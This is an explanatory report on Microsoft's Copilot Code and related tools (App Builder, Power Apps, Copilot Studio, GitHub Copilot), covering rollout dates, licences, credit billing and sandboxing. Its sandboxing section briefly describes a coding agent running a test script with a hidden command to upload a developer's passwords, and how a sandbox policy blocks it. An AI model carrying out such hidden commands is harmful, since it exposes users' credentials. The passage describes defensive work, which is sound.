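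- 21 October: Microsoft officially began the Frontier release, three weeks later than planned. Going by Quickenden's post, some people had Code slightly earlier.
- 17 November: At Ignite, Microsoft's yearly conference for business customers, Spataro promised general availability for Code "in the coming weeks", the same words as in September.
- 18 November: Office Watch told its readers to expect general availability in December.
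- 4 December: The preview for individuals opened, as reported by Giret (2026), in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available for Insiders*.

The broad availability promised in September had therefore not arrived by 5 December, ten weeks after the announcement. A release later in December would still fit what Spataro said at Ignite. Microsoft's (2026) list of new Copilot features for November has no heading for Code, which suggests that little changed for Code's users that month.

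Many Microsoft features besides Code are not yet generally available. Office Watch counted 215 separate features among the Ignite announcements, of which only 76 were generally available and 109 were previews or limited to Frontier. It also warns that general availability doesn't mean every customer gets a feature, because access still depends on the licence. General availability should remove the need to join Frontier to use Code, but the other conditions may well remain.

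### What an employee needs

Microsoft has documented the general rules of the Frontier program, but the details about Code come mostly from Quickenden's October account.

| Condition | What it means for the manager | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The company has to assign the manager a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence | Microsoft, for the whole Frontier program |
| Frontier | The company has to join, and administrators may give access to some people and not others | Microsoft, for the whole Frontier program |
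| Code itself | The IT department has to enable it | Quickenden |
| Credits | The IT department has to grant Copilot Credits | Quickenden |
| Device | The manager needs the Copilot app on Windows, on a Mac or on the web | Quickenden |
| Region | Neither Microsoft's October post nor Quickenden mentions a limit by country | No stated rule |

A manager can meet only two or three of these conditions alone and needs to persuade somebody else to meet the rest. To set up Frontier, Microsoft requires an account with one of three administrator roles, covering AI, security or Office apps, which not everyone in the IT department has. For Cowork, Microsoft also requires the organisation to allow models from Anthropic. Its October post on Code doesn't mention such a rule.

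The first cost of using Code is a Copilot licence. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, put the standard price in July at $30 per person per month with a one-year commitment, which comes to $360 a year for the manager. The company also needs an eligible Microsoft 365 or Office 365 plan.

Code seems likely to still require this licence once it leaves Frontier. Cowork did when it became generally available in June, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing* (2026), and Microsoft charges for the two in much the same way. But Office Watch complains that Microsoft rarely says which licence a new Copilot feature needs, so a company would do well to check before planning a project around Code.

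### The preview for individuals

As promised, Microsoft has opened the Code preview to Premium and Pro subscribers, but only to those who live in the United States or Canada and belong to the Windows Insider program, in which people try unfinished versions of Windows. Estadão's *Microsoft lança prévia do Copilot Code para testadores do Windows* reports that there is no date yet for other countries or the general public.

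According to Punto Informatico's *Copilot Code disponibile in anteprima per gli abbonati*, subscribers sign in with a personal Microsoft account and need version 157.0.4341.60 or later of the Copilot app. They don't need an administrator's approval or an employer's credits. Estadão reports that Code uses part of the subscription's AI allowance.

Microsoft's examples for this audience are mostly domestic: a reading log, a household spending dashboard and a community event website with a sign-up form. Code can also sort a crowded Downloads folder into monthly folders.

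In this preview, Code works inside the project's own folder and by default asks permission before it opens other locations, connects to the internet, runs commands or deletes files. Microsoft's October post didn't say whether Code asks before it touches files on someone's computer. Punto Informatico reports that a sandbox, on by default for projects on the computer, limits which files and network resources Code can reach. Users choose how closely to supervise the work. In Interactive mode they can give directions along the way, Plan mode shows the intended approach before Code changes anything, and Automatic mode interrupts them less. Microsoft may have set up the version for companies differently.

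An employee whose company isn't in Frontier could try building the conference tracker with a personal subscription. Code accepts spreadsheets, PDFs and other files as attachments, so this could work for a simple list of jobs. But a personal account wouldn't normally give Copilot access to the team's work email or chats, and the IT department might object to copying the speakers' details into it.

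### What uses up credits

A Copilot licence covers everyday use, such as asking questions in Chat. Microsoft bills Code, Cowork, Autopilot and parts of Copilot in SharePoint separately in Copilot Credits, according to *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026).

Everyday use also has limits. Licensed users who reach their limit for a model can continue with Auto or with usage-based billing, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026).

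Neowin reports that the number of credits Cowork uses depends on model use, context retrieval, tool calls and runtime. If Code works the same way, the conference tracker would use credits when the AI model writes the program, when Copilot searches the manager's emails for requirements and when the harness runs commands, as well as for the time the work takes. Each later change would use more credits, so the manager would pay less by deciding on the status choices beforehand than by working them out over ten rounds of revision.

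The charges may continue after the manager has finished building. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reports that in September Microsoft added both Code and Copilot Managed Runtime to its tools for controlling usage-based spending. This suggests that running a published app costs money, as building it does. If six people open the tracker every morning for six months, the hosting could cost more than the original request.

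### Why the monthly cost is hard to predict

To estimate its bill, a company needs to know the price of a credit and how many credits a typical job takes. Neowin reported in June that Microsoft charged pay-as-you-go customers one cent per credit. That price was for Cowork, but it probably applies to Code too, because Microsoft describes credits as a common currency for its usage-based services.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how many credits Code uses, though it has published credit rates for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Collab365's *Microsoft starts metering Copilot agents and Cowork with pay-as-you-go credits* lists, for example, one credit for a classic answer, two for a generative answer (one that an AI model writes) and five for an agent action. At one cent per credit, 1,000 generative answers would cost $20, unless the users' licences already cover them.

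With Code, $20 buys 2,000 credits, which might be enough to build several conference trackers or might run out halfway through the first. The rate for running a finished app is also missing, so any monthly total for the tracker would be a guess.

A fixed price per app might not be practical, because a tracker may take one person a single request and another person forty. Microsoft could still publish the typical cost of a few sample projects. Until it does, a company can measure the cost by letting one employee build a small app under a low spending limit and checking how many credits it used.

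Companies may have to pay for Code even while it is a preview. Quickenden says the Frontier version already bills usage to the organisation's credits. When Cowork was in Frontier, early users paid nothing for several months, and Neowin reports that Microsoft began billing them on 1 July.

### Who pays and who sets the limits

Employers pay for Code at work, either by buying credits in advance or by paying as they go, and their administrators decide how much people may spend. Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* describes a cost dashboard in the Microsoft 365 admin center where administrators can allocate credits, set access policies and track what drives costs. The guide dates from June, when the dashboard covered only Cowork and Work IQ's connection for outside software. Microsoft added Code to the dashboard in September.

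The dashboard offers budgets, alerts and hard caps. An alert notifies an administrator when spending reaches a certain level, but people can keep working. A hard cap stops further spending. This protects the company from a large bill, but it could leave the manager unable to fix a faulty reminder two days before the conference. The company could avoid this by setting an alert well below the cap, so that somebody has time to decide whether to spend more on the tracker.

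Employees can check their usage before they reach the cap. According to Millward, they can see their credit usage, remaining credits and usage history inside Copilot. The history could help the manager learn which kinds of request use the most credits, but it can't show in advance how many the next one will use.

Many smaller companies leave these decisions to a *solution provider*, a firm that sells and manages Microsoft products for its customers. Microsoft has given these firms a tool called FinOps for AI that lets them set budgets, limits and policies for Code and the hosting service. Chris Regan, managing partner of B&R Business Solutions, a solution provider in New Jersey, told CRN that most customers still stay within the AI use included in their licences. But the firm is increasingly turning on pay-as-you-go billing for customers with more advanced needs, with quotas to control the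 cost.

Some users exhaust these quotas about a week into the month and then repeatedly ask for more. At that pace, they would need roughly four times the quota to last the month. Regan described them as people "we would have never expected in a million years" to use these tools.

Regan's account comes from one firm, and CRN published it on 29 September, before Code reached Frontier customers. It is about AI agents and other advanced tasks, so people building trackers with Code may behave differently. Still, it gives companies a reason not to base a budget on job titles, since the heaviest user of Code could be a conference organiser.

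### Small businesses and 2 November

Microsoft sells small and midsize companies a separate licence called Microsoft 365 Copilot Business. In September it planned to turn on usage-based billing for eligible services by default for these customers from 2 November. A small company might then have run up charges without anyone there deciding to allow them, but its employees could have tried the metered features without first finding out whom to ask.

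The change probably didn't happen on that date. By 9 November, CRN had published a story headlined "Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback", which Millward (2026) lists as related coverage in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*. The headline doesn't give a new date. Small companies may want to check their billing settings to avoid surprises.

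Microsoft did make a different change on 2 November, when it began limiting Copilot Chat for people without a paid Copilot licence. The limits applied first to organisations with up to 2,000 Microsoft 365 seats and a week later to larger ones. Administrators can't see or adjust them, and Microsoft doesn't publish them because they can vary during the day. They affect Code only indirectly, by giving companies another reason to buy the paid licence.

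### How many people have a Copilot licence

Nadella's July figure of more than 30 million paid seats is far below the number of people who have Microsoft's Office software at work. In January 2026 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that the company had more than 450 million paid commercial seats of Microsoft 365. Thirty million is just under 7% of that, but this is only an estimate because both figures are rounded and they are half a year apart.

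A seat is one person's licence, so the 7% is a share of users, not companies. The share of companies that pay for at least some licences could be much higher, because a firm with 1,000 Office users and only 50 Copilot licences is still a paying customer. The 7% also includes any licences that companies have bought but nobody uses.

If Code keeps the licence requirement after it leaves Frontier, about fourteen out of fifteen people with Microsoft 365 at work would need a new licence to build anything with it. Microsoft could quickly drop the requirement, since it charges for each use of Code anyway.

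## App Builder, Copilot Studio and Power Apps: Microsoft's other tools for people who do not program

Employees who can't get Code can use other Microsoft tools to build apps without being programmers. Microsoft has sold Power Apps for about ten years. In October 2025 it previewed App Builder, which makes a small app from a conversation, much as Code does now. In September 2026 it announced app building in Cowork and Copilot Studio, and a month later it told customers it would close App Builder.

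### Building an app by hand in Power Apps

Power Apps belongs to Power Platform, a family of low-code products that Microsoft introduced in about 2016. Microsoft calls the people who build with these products *makers*. In a *canvas app*, one of the main kinds of Power App, the maker arranges the screen freely, as on a PowerPoint slide. To build the conference tracker this way, the manager would go through steps like these:

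1. Make a SharePoint list of the thirty jobs, with columns for the person responsible, the due date and the status.
2. Create an app and connect it to the list.
3. Place *controls* on the screen, such as a scrolling display of jobs, a menu of statuses and a button marked "Done".
4. Write formulas that determine what each control shows or does.
5. Test the app, publish it and share it with the team.

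The formulas are in Power Fx, a language that resembles Excel's. For example, `Filter(Jobs, Status = "Blocked")` shows only the blocked jobs. The formula `Patch(Jobs, ThisItem, {Status: "Done"})`, attached to the button, changes a job's status in the SharePoint list. Someone who is good at Excel could probably guess what the first formula does, but few people could write the second without help. Email alerts take more work, because something has to check the due dates every morning. Makers often do this with Power Automate, Power Platform's product for automations.

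This manual work has one advantage over Code, which is that a manager who writes the rule for late jobs has to decide exactly when a job becomes late.

Power Platform, the product family that includes Power Apps, had 56 million monthly active users in early 2025, 27% more than a year before, according to Advania's commentary *Analysing Microsoft results Q3 FY25*. In an older post, Microsoft said Power Apps alone had more than 25 million monthly users.

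Neither number measures how many people build apps. An employee who opens a colleague's holiday-request app once a month probably counts as a user. Microsoft also says in the older post that teams of professionals deliver a growing share of the apps, so some of these users may use apps that developers made.

Microsoft wanted a much larger audience. In The Letter Two's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Gets the Power to Build Apps and Automate Workflows*, Lamanna says the aim is to let everybody who uses Office do "some lightweight development". He suggested to VentureBeat that Copilot could eventually bring the number of builders to 500 million. That is about nine times the 56 million, and the increase in builders would have to be larger still if many of the 56 million only use what others have built.

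### App Builder: an app from a conversation

App Builder was Microsoft's first attempt to reach people who do not program through Copilot. The preview began on 28 October 2025 for Frontier customers in the United States, according to Microsoft's *App Builder agent available via Frontier starting October 28*. In his announcement for Microsoft, Lamanna said that a team preparing a product launch, for example, could ask for an app to track milestones, assign tasks and show the campaign's progress on a dashboard.

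Microsoft (2026) explains the steps in a January help page. The user adds App Builder to Copilot from a store of agents and describes the app, such as a sign-up sheet for product demonstrations. App Builder works out which columns the data needs and makes a screen for entering and viewing it. The user can ask for changes, such as showing each participant's details on a card, and press Play to try the app as colleagues would see it. The user can then share the finished app with a link, as they would a Word document.

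New information goes into Microsoft Lists, a program for simple shared tables, so the user doesn't have to set up a database. App Builder could also use documents, spreadsheets and other work files. Lamanna told VentureBeat that someone could ask for "an app for Project Spartan" and Copilot would learn from the company's messages what Project Spartan was.

App Builder could have made a basic conference tracker a year before Code, but the reminders would have come from a second agent, Workflows. Microsoft released it on the same day as App Builder to automate jobs such as sending emails and posting in Teams. One example was a message every Monday listing upcoming launch deadlines, with tasks taken from Planner, Microsoft's to-do program. The announcement contains no example of a workflow reading the list that stores an App Builder app's data, so the manager might have had to keep the tasks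 in two places.

The January help page also lists a good many limits:

- The columns were fixed once App Builder had created them. A manager who forgot to ask for a "supplier" column couldn't add it to the list later.
- Apps couldn't call outside services, so the tracker couldn't check contracts in another company's program.
- Makers could neither see nor change the code.
- An app kept its first name for good.
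- Anyone in the organisation who had the link and could use Copilot could open the app and see all its data, including any costs from the managers-only budget.

The page also contradicts itself on something more basic, whether people can add data to a list. It says in one place that they can, and in the next that they can't once App Builder has created the list. A tracker that can't accept jobs beyond the first thirty would be of little use, so the manager would have needed to test this first.

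App Builder was more convenient than the tools that followed in two respects. The ordinary $30 Copilot subscription covered it at no extra charge. It was also clearer what happened to apps when their owners left. According to VentureBeat, the apps stayed available for 60 days, during which a manager could claim them, and administrators could give an app a new owner. Microsoft hasn't explained as clearly who takes over apps on Copilot Managed Runtime.

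### The promise of "no cliffs"

Users of easy building tools often come to need something the tool can't do, and then have to start again in a professional one. Lamanna said people dislike easy tools if they have to "throw everything away and start over". His answer was a "mantra called no cliffs", meaning that somebody whose app became too complicated for App Builder could open it in Power Apps and continue there. Very sophisticated users could go on to Azure, Microsoft's cloud for developers.

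Suppose the company wants to use the conference tracker for forty events a year and show the costs only to the finance department. App Builder can't hide the costs from anyone who has the app's link. In Power Apps, someone could connect the tracker to Dataverse, which can give people different permissions for different records, and add custom code for anything the ordinary controls can't do.

Somebody still has to design the Dataverse tables, move the existing jobs into them and check that every screen reads from them. VentureBeat describes opening the app and connecting Dataverse, but not how the old data gets there. The manager would also need to learn Power Apps or find a colleague who knows it.

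The move could also cost money. Apps that use Dataverse normally require a Power Apps Premium licence, which Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft ends free AI Builder credits in Power Apps licences this November* puts at about $20 per person per month. The original team of six would pay about $120 a month for a tracker that used to come with Copilot. Lamanna's promise was that people could keep their app as it grew, not that growing it would be free or easy.

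### What happened to App Builder

On 18 November 2025, three weeks after App Builder, Microsoft launched a similar tool inside Power Apps. It was called Vibe, after *vibe coding*, the practice of making software by telling an AI what to do without studying the code. Niiranen (2026) recalls in *From preview to preview* that Vibe was the headline feature of Power Apps at that year's Ignite. It worked only in the United States, but Microsoft invited Power Apps makers everywhere to try it.

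On 12 October 2026, Microsoft announced that it would close both tools. From the middle of that month, people could no longer create new apps in either. Microsoft set the closing date for 30 November, seven weeks after the announcement, and warned that people would no longer be able to use the old tools to access any app they hadn't migrated by then.

Niiranen wonders whether anyone was using the two tools and, if so, whether Microsoft should withdraw them so suddenly. Customers had to move from one preview to another, a year after Microsoft had presented the first as the future of app development.

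According to Microsoft's guide to moving Vibe apps, the maker downloads the app's code and attaches it to a request in Cowork or Copilot Studio, where an agent builds a new app that matches the old one as closely as it can. The existing data stays in place, but the connections to it don't carry over, and tables that the maker never published are lost.

A rebuilt app needs careful checking because the agent may create sample data if the request doesn't name the existing data. A manager could open the new conference tracker, see thirty believable jobs and not notice at first that nobody on the team had entered them. The guide also warns that rebuilt apps can't yet use Dataverse tables in an organisation's default environment. The published warning still includes a note to Microsoft staff to "Confirm with engineering".

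The guide is for Vibe apps, and its manual method may not have worked for App Builder. Makers couldn't see App Builder's code in January. Unless Microsoft changed this later, they had no code to download and had to rely on a built-in migration option that Microsoft promised in its October notice.

Lamanna's promise was about apps that outgrow their tool. Microsoft withdrew the tool instead, but the effect on the maker is still close to the cliff he described. The data and perhaps the code survive, but somebody has to rebuild the app and test it from the beginning.

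### Building apps in Cowork and Copilot Studio

In September 2026, Cunningham presented two new places to build apps by conversation. In Cowork, a Frontier user types `/app` and describes what the app should do. In Copilot Studio, which makers previously used mainly for agents, the user picks "App (Preview)" on the opening screen. Cunningham expected the Copilot Studio version to appear within about a week, but it took a month. According to a Microsoft notice to administrators, the public preview started around 13 October and would reach customers region by region.

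Cowork and Copilot Studio overlap, but Cowork is convenient for an office worker who already uses Copilot and wants an app as part of that work, while Copilot Studio is better for someone who wants to combine several kinds of software. Moore (2026), in *Build apps, workflows, and agents together*, distinguishes the app, which is the screen people use, from workflows, which follow fixed steps, and agents, which can adapt to circumstances. For the conference, the app would be the tracker. A workflow could send the reminders at nine every morning, and an agent could read the suppliers' emails and suggest which jobs are blocked.

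Developers can also use both tools. Constellation Research's *Microsoft adds native app building to Copilot Studio* explains that office workers can build by conversation while developers inspect and improve the code underneath. According to the notice to administrators, people can also open an app from Cowork in Copilot Studio and continue editing it there. This is a newer version of "no cliffs", with Copilot Studio in place of Power Apps.

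The apps can change information in other systems as well as display it. vmorecloud's *Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio Now Let You Build Full Business Apps* (2026) summarises two of Microsoft's examples. One is an app for new employees that shows their progress, suggests training material and updates their records. The other gives repair technicians information from an outside system and writes their results back. App Builder, by contrast, couldn't reach outside services at all. Mistakes are also more serious in these apps, because a faulty rule could put wrong entries into the company's real records.

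In November, Pasión por la tecnología published a test of the Copilot Studio version. González Martín described the app he wanted and chose an effort level, much as in Code. Copilot Studio then built the app in his personal environment and showed a preview, which he could adjust for phones and other devices. After he published the app, it appeared on the home page of Copilot Managed Runtime, where he could share it.

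Copilot Studio may ask whether to keep an app's data in SharePoint lists or only in memory, but it didn't ask in this test. Data in memory usually disappears when the app closes, so the team could enter all thirty jobs in the conference tracker on Monday and find an empty list on Tuesday. The manager should name a SharePoint list in the request, then add a job, close the app and reopen it to check that the job is still there.

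### What the new builders cost

Both tools use Copilot Credits. Constellation Research reports that Microsoft charges for running apps as well as building them, and González Martín also found that using an app takes credits. Code's published apps use the same hosting, which makes it more likely that they will also cost money to run.

The two tools differ in their licence requirements and where their credits come from. Cowork requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. The migration guide lists only access to Copilot Studio as a requirement for using that tool, so it may suit an employee whose company hasn't bought them a Copilot licence. Copilot Studio apps use the credits assigned to the environment where the maker is working. Administrators manage these credits in the Power Platform admin center, as they do credits for agents.

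Collab365 Spaces lists a prepaid pack at about $200 a month for 25,000 credits, or 0.8 cents each. In June, Microsoft charged pay-as-you-go customers one cent per credit for Cowork. Because unused credits generally don't carry over, the pack is cheaper only for a company that uses more than 20,000 credits a month. A company with one conference tracker may spend less by paying as it goes.

### Coding agents inside Power Apps

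Microsoft has continued to develop Power Apps alongside the newer tools. On 1 September 2026, *Turbocharge your canvas development with the canvas authoring agent plugin* (Scott, 2026) announced the general release of an add-on that lets outside coding agents work on canvas apps. According to Collab365 Spaces' *AI coding agents can now edit live Power Apps canvas apps*, the maker opens an existing app, turns on shared editing and connects an agent such as GitHub Copilot or Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent can then look at the app's controls and data, write formulas, check its changes and send them back to the open app.

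The result is still an ordinary canvas app that the maker can edit by hand. If the manager had built the conference tracker in Power Apps and the "blocked" filter stopped working, an agent could repair the filter's formula without replacing the app. Collab365 Spaces recommends starting with a small job of this kind on an unimportant app. It warns that weak filters and layouts that fail on phones will reach users if the maker accepts the agent's changes without checking them.

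This helps experienced makers and developers more than beginners, since few office workers have a coding agent on their computer. Microsoft later previewed a simpler arrangement in which makers invite an agent from the Power Apps editor, but they need a GitHub account. For people who prefer Cowork, Microsoft has released a Dataverse plugin that turns a request into database tables, sample data and a published app. The user approves every change, and the plugin works under the user's own permissions.

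Apps that people built years ago in Power Apps may also become useful to Copilot. At Ignite in November, Microsoft extended Work IQ to information in Power Apps and Dynamics 365, its software for sales, finance and other departments. Niiranen (2026), in *Perspectives on Ignite 2026*, is more hopeful about this than about having Copilot search large numbers of documents, because business apps keep their data in an orderly form. He admits he is biased because he has built such apps for a couple of decades, and he wants to see how well the feature works in practice. If it works, Copilot could learn from an existing Power App which jobs the events team had last year and suggest them for a new tracker.

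### Whether Code replaces App Builder

Microsoft hasn't said it does. The table compares the other tools as of autumn 2026, using Microsoft's documents and González Martín's test.

| Tool | Intended user | Where the data goes | Where the app runs | Main controls | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Apps | Makers who will assemble an app and write formulas, and professional teams | SharePoint, Dataverse and other connected systems | Power Platform | Power Platform admin center, with rules on connectors | Available and still in development |
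| App Builder | Any office worker with a Copilot licence | Microsoft Lists | Inside Microsoft 365, with the app stored in a SharePoint site | Microsoft 365 and Power Platform admin centers | Closed to new apps since mid-October, with retirement set for 30 November |
| Apps in Cowork | Office workers who already use Copilot | SharePoint, Dataverse and other connected systems | Copilot Managed Runtime | Microsoft 365 admin center, with rules on connectors and sharing | Frontier preview since September |
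| Apps in Copilot Studio | Office workers and developers, especially those who also need agents or workflows | Memory, SharePoint or Dataverse | Copilot Managed Runtime | Microsoft 365 admin center for access, Power Platform admin center for credits | Public preview since October |

Judging by the dates, Code looks like a successor to App Builder. Microsoft stopped new work in App Builder in mid-October and released Code to Frontier customers on 21 October. Both tools are for office workers who describe a small app in Copilot. In September, Niiranen also expected Microsoft to promote Code as its main tool for making apps on Copilot Managed Runtime.

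But in the retirement notice, as Niiranen quotes it, Microsoft directs makers to Cowork and Copilot Studio and doesn't mention Code. The migration guide lists the same two options. Microsoft may have left Code out because no customer could use it when the notice was published, so it would have been odd to send people there with seven weeks left. Microsoft may also see Code as a broader tool, since it makes desktop widgets and works with files on the user's computer, neither of which App Builder's help page mentions.

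Code shares Copilot Managed Runtime with the two official replacements, and they may also share a harness. Niiranen identifies Code's harness as GitHub Copilot's. According to an editors' note on Moore's post, the GitHub Copilot harness, which Copilot Studio also uses, is now called the Microsoft Copilot harness. Microsoft hasn't described any parts that Code and App Builder share, or a way to transfer an App Builder app into Code.

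A manager with an old App Builder tracker could still try to rebuild it in Code by describing it again and pointing Copilot to the list of jobs. In early December, a manager at a company outside Frontier could only ask for access to the Copilot Studio preview, if it had reached their region, or learn enough Power Apps to build the tracker by hand.

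## GitHub Copilot: the developers' tool built on the same technology

GitHub Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for professional software developers. Like Code, it can build a small app from a description, but developers mostly use it to change existing programs. They normally have a code repository and know enough to judge whether a change to it is right.

### Where developers use it

GitHub Copilot comes in several forms:

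- In a code editor such as VS Code, it completes code as the developer types. Microsoft also offers an *agent mode* there, which takes on tasks with several steps.
- In a terminal, developers type requests to GitHub Copilot CLI (short for command-line interface).
- In the desktop app, new in 2026, a developer can run several agents at once. TheWinCentral's *GitHub Copilot app generally available* explains that each one works on its own copy of the project, so two agents don't overwrite each other's changes.
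- On the GitHub website, a developer can assign a task to an agent that works on GitHub's computers and asks for a review when it has finished.

The desktop app is the closest to Code and much easier to get. On 6 July, GitHub opened it to everyone with a GitHub account, including people on the free plan (GitHub, 2026). An employee whose company isn't in Frontier could ask it for a conference tracker today, if their IT department allows the app. But they would have to supply the team's schedule and find somewhere to host the result.

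Agents have increased the amount of code that people have to check. In June GitHub (2026) counted more than 1.4 billion *commits* (recorded sets of changes) a month, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. By late October, agents were starting 40% of pull requests, according to Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026). LeMagIT's *GitHub Copilot s’insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026) describes GitHub as catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and betting that good supervision of agents will set it apart.

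### What "the same underlying technology" means

In his launch post, which Gibson reprints, Spataro wrote that Code has "the same underlying technology as GitHub Copilot". He didn't say whether he meant the AI model, the harness or something else. Of these, Microsoft has confirmed only that the two products share the harness.

On 28 October, Microsoft confirmed that GitHub's engineers built the harness and that it runs Code, Copilot Studio, the GitHub Copilot app, the CLI and VS Code, according to Nopanen (2026) in *Microsoft Copilot harness across Foundry and Copilot Studio*. Microsoft (2026) removed GitHub's name from the harness the same day, "to reflect its broader role across Microsoft".

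Besides running the model's commands, the harness controls when the model is called and what it receives, according to a Microsoft definition quoted in Lubenheimer's *Copilot Studio Has Three Harnesses Now* (2026). Its design can matter more than the choice of model. Microsoft gave agents in Copilot Studio the same tasks on this new harness and on another called Standard. The new harness raised the pass rate by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and by 22.1 points with an Anthropic model, while changing the model made little difference. When a tool failed, agents on the new harness kept trying to solve the problem in 84–91% of cases, compared with fewer than 7% on Standard.

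Standard was a weak baseline, though. According to Lubenheimer, it follows rules that a person has written in advance, so it can do little to adapt when something fails. Abo Sheasha (2026), in *Copilot in Visual Studio Just Got a Major Upgrade*, reports a result closer to programming. The same model solved more tasks in the programming language C# after Microsoft moved the chat in Visual Studio, one of its code editors, to the shared harness. Neither result measures how well Code builds apps for people who can't read the apps' code.

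It is less clear whether Code and GitHub Copilot use the same models. Nopanen says the harness works with more than 20, and Spataro says Copilot's users can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic if their organisation allows it, so the choices probably overlap. But GitHub Copilot also has Copilot Fusion, which GitHub launched in late October. Cross (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Gains Autonomous Agent Capabilities* that, in GitHub's own benchmarks, Fusion's strongest version came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Code on an index of coding agents, at about half the cost per task. If Code doesn't use Fusion, the same request could produce quite different programs in the two products.

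Code and GitHub Copilot could behave differently even with the same model and harness. Microsoft's product teams and outside developers can build on the harness through a software development kit. GitHub's *Copilot SDK is now generally available* (2026) explains that they can add tools, replace the built-in ones and rewrite parts of the model's standing instructions, including those that set its tone and safety rules. Microsoft could, for example, tell the model to avoid technical terms in Code and use them in GitHub Copilot.

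The two products differ most in what surrounds the harness. Code comes with Work IQ and Copilot Managed Runtime, so it can look up what a team agreed in a meeting and host the app afterwards. GitHub Copilot is part of a developer's usual routine of repositories, tests and reviews. Nopanen points out that when Microsoft improves the harness, every product that uses it benefits. A fault in the harness could presumably affect all of them too.

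### One change, from request to release

Suppose the company that runs the conference also has a website where guests buy tickets. Groups of five or more get 20% off, but the site counts cancelled tickets. Four people can therefore buy a fifth ticket, cancel it and keep the discount. A developer could fix this with GitHub Copilot as follows:

1. The developer writes an *issue*, GitHub's name for a description of a fault or task, and assigns it to Copilot. A good issue includes an example, such as "five tickets, one cancelled: no discount".
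2. The agent starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), copies the repository onto it and looks through the code, as Windows Report's *Microsoft unveils GitHub Copilot agent that can code for you* (2025) explains. It might find that two files calculate the discount, one for the checkout page and one for invoices.
3. The agent changes both files and runs the project's *tests*, small programs that check whether the site still works. One test might buy five tickets and check that the price is right. If a test fails, the agent can read the error and try again.
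4. The agent opens a pull request, which shows each line it has added or removed, and asks the developer to review it.
5. The developer or a colleague reads the changes and comments on them. The agent revises the code in response.
6. Once the tests pass and the reviewers approve, someone *merges* the change, which adds it to the main version of the code. The company then puts the new version on its web servers.

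The review in step 5 can catch mistakes that the tests miss. A reviewer might ask what happens if one member of a group of five falls ill after the group has paid. Under the new rule the group no longer qualifies for the discount, so the site might bill the other four for the difference. All the tests could pass because none covers this case. If the agent wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as its code.

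Developers can automate some of the last step in the desktop app, where an agent can watch the tests, fix failures, respond to reviewers and complete the merge. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* says that developers decide which of these steps the agent may take. A careful team could let the agent fix a failed test but have a person complete the merge.

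### What a Code user skips

The conference manager who builds a tracker in Code describes it, tries a preview and publishes it, without needing to write issues or open pull requests. Microsoft says in its October post that people who get code from an AI model still have to set up an environment for it, host the app, share it and manage it over time. Code and its hosting service do much of this work.

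Some of the checks may disappear along with the work:

- Nobody else has to read the change. If the manager misunderstands a rule, the tracker will contain the misunderstanding.
- A new tracker has no tests left over from earlier faults. On the ticket site, developers can add a test each time they fix something, so that the same fault doesn't return unnoticed.
- The manager may have no separate test environment.

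GitHub Copilot doesn't guarantee these checks either. A developer working alone can merge a change that nobody else has read, and some projects have no tests. The checks come from the company's rules and habits. IT departments usually apply these to important software, but few would apply them to a tracker they don't know about.

For six people and thirty jobs, the shorter process is probably worth the risk, since a wrong reminder is only a nuisance. The ticket site is different because a mistake there takes money from customers. If the manager later wants the tracker to pay suppliers as well as list them, a developer should review it first.

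### Accounts, billing and source code

The table compares GitHub Copilot with Code as of early December 2026.

| | GitHub Copilot | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Professional software developers | Office workers and others who don't program |
| Account | GitHub account | Microsoft account from work, or a personal one in the preview for individuals |
| Free version | Yes | No |
| Billing | A plan, with GitHub's AI Credits for agents' work in companies | A Copilot licence at work, plus Copilot Credits |
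| Source code | The developer works with it directly | The user can open it but doesn't have to |
| Where the finished program runs | Wherever the developers choose | The user's computer or Copilot Managed Runtime |

The billing units are easy to confuse. Cross reports that since 28 October companies have paid for GitHub Copilot's agents in AI Credits, at one cent each. Microsoft charged the same price for a Copilot Credit in June. The matching price doesn't mean that credits for one product will pay for the other.

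The two products also differ in how a company pays to run a finished app. Pasión por la tecnología says that both creating and using an app from Code take Copilot Credits. With GitHub Copilot, the credits pay for the agent's work, and the company pays separately to run the program. A company that already has a web server with spare capacity might pay almost nothing extra to run a small tracker.

GitHub Copilot works best for companies that keep their code on GitHub. Microsoft says Copilot also works with other services, but that many of its newest agent features require a GitHub repository.

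### Local sandboxing in GitHub Copilot

On 7 October 2026, GitHub (2026) made *local sandboxing* generally available, to limit what an agent's commands can do on a developer's own computer. It works in the CLI, the desktop app and some VS Code sessions, and costs nothing extra.

The developer or the organisation first sets a policy. It can specify which folders the agent's commands may read or change, whether they can reach the internet or the office network, and whether they can use the developer's saved GitHub login. Microsoft eXecution Container, or MXC, then translates the policy into the computer's own security controls on Windows, macOS or Linux.

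For example, the policy for the ticket site could allow changes only in the site's folder and block internet access. If the agent ran a test script containing a hidden command to upload the developer's passwords, the operating system would stop the upload. Companies can also require sandboxing and set rules that developers can't weaken.

These limits apply to the agent's commands, whichever model Copilot uses. They don't control where the model runs, so a cloud model may still receive parts of the ticket site's code. Some developers may be able to avoid that by running a model on their own computer. *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026) describes plans for Copilot to choose automatically between local and cloud models on certain powerful Windows PCs.

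Code also has a sandbox, but it may work differently from GitHub Copilot's, since GitHub's announcement covers only GitHub Copilot. *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot SDK 2.0* (Nikoletich and Sanderson, 2026) explains that most teams at Microsoft give each session its own sandbox, and that the new kit no longer assumes the harness controls the machine it runs on. A product team can therefore use the shared harness and choose its own way of isolating the code.

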